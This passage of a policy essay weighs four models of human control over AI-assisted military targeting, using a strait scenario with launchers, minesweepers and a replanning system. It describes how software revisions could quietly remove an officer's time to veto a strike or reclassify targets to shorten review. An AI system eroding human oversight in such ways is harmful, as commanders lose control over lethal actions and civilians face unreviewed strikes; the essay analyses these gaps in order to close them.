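People can make this decision with lawyers present and time to think, and it still applies when the enemy jams communications. Supporters can also point to NATO's target lists, which a commander signs once.

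When the plan changes, someone has to check whether the commander's approval still covers it. The plan's limits alone may not settle this. The commander approved attacks on the launchers on the assumption that they would stay on open coast, so their move into the port town should end that approval even if nobody wrote a rule about towns. The commander would therefore have to record the plan's assumptions as well as its limits, and the software would have to check both at every revision and stop the affected part when one no longer held. This would have saved the channel on day five only if somebody had thought to record the assumption that the enemy had no ship it was willing to lose.

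### A person monitors and can veto

Under the April manual, people are expected to monitor actions that AI initiates. Tadross and Jonker of Scale AI want commanders to move to this role, and the June memorandum's definition of controllability would allow it.

Their best argument is that human attention is scarce. As with an AI checker, reviewers who look only at the actions the software flags have more time for each one while the rest of the force keeps moving, but nobody checks the actions the software fails to flag.

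A veto is useful only if people have time to use it. The Department of Defense directive defines a supervised weapon as one that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A plan that leaves enough time for this may no longer do so after a revision minutes later. In the earlier example, the officer needed 17 minutes to call off a drone that was 18 minutes from its target. If the software then reassigned the strike to a drone 8 minutes away, she would lose her veto without anyone having decided to remove it. To prevent this, the software would have to recalculate the remaining time after every revision and wait for approval whenever an officer would have too little time to stop the strike.

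### Machines act alone where delay costs lives

Ships' missile defences, such as Phalanx, already work this way. The directive exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they fire only at equipment and defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks. The April manual raises the possibility of complete autonomy more broadly.

CSIS researchers Bondar and Mande want American forces to start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now. They argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia is learning from each engagement in Ukraine. Removing people from the front also protects them. Rescuing the two crew members of a US F-15E that went down over Iran on 2 April 2026 involved 155 aircraft. Bondar and Mande's evidence about Russia is mixed, because they write both that it is already fielding fully autonomous systems and that nobody has fielded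 a drone with true autonomy from start to finish.

"Where delay costs lives" could cover both a missile in flight that may kill a crew within a minute and a launcher on the shore that might do so tomorrow. The directive's exemption for crewed ships is limited to intercepting attacks. But another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and it doesn't require the attack to be sudden. If the minesweepers had no crews, a headquarters might argue that a system protecting them by bombing launchers on the shore needs no senior review, even though a delay would mean losing only machines.

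Replanning makes it important to tie the permission to a task instead of a weapon. Suppose a drone may shoot down incoming missiles without human approval, and the software then reassigns it to attack the warehouses in the port town. If the permission belongs to the drone, the drone can now bomb a building without approval. A permission that covered only missile interception would end when the drone was reassigned.

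### Combining the four

The table applies each view to three changes in the strait.

| Change | Approve every strike | Approve the plan and its limits | Monitor and veto | Act alone where delay costs lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second drone takes over a strike on open coast | Goes ahead if the risk to civilians is the same | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, and an officer can see the change | A person decides |
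| The launchers move beside the hospital | Needs a new approval | Stops if a limit or recorded assumption excludes towns | Goes ahead unless an officer stops it | A person decides, because no attack is under way |
| A missile is seconds from a minesweeper | Nobody can approve in time | Defences fire | Defences fire | Defences fire |

Few people would apply one view to a whole campaign. Supporters of human approval usually accept missile defence without it, and someone who wants machines to act alone there may still want a person to decide on a strike that could affect a hospital. An article in The Cove proposes that Australia publish a matrix covering five phases of targeting, three speeds (deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive) and three roles for AI, with a separate standard for the commander in each of the 45 combinations. The article leaves the defence ministry to set those standards.

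Such a matrix would make "appropriate" much more specific, but targets would move between its cells as the plan changed. A launcher on the prepared list at dawn is a deliberate target, but if it drives off at noon, it may become time-sensitive and get a shorter review. If the software makes that reclassification, it also determines how much human checking the strike receives.
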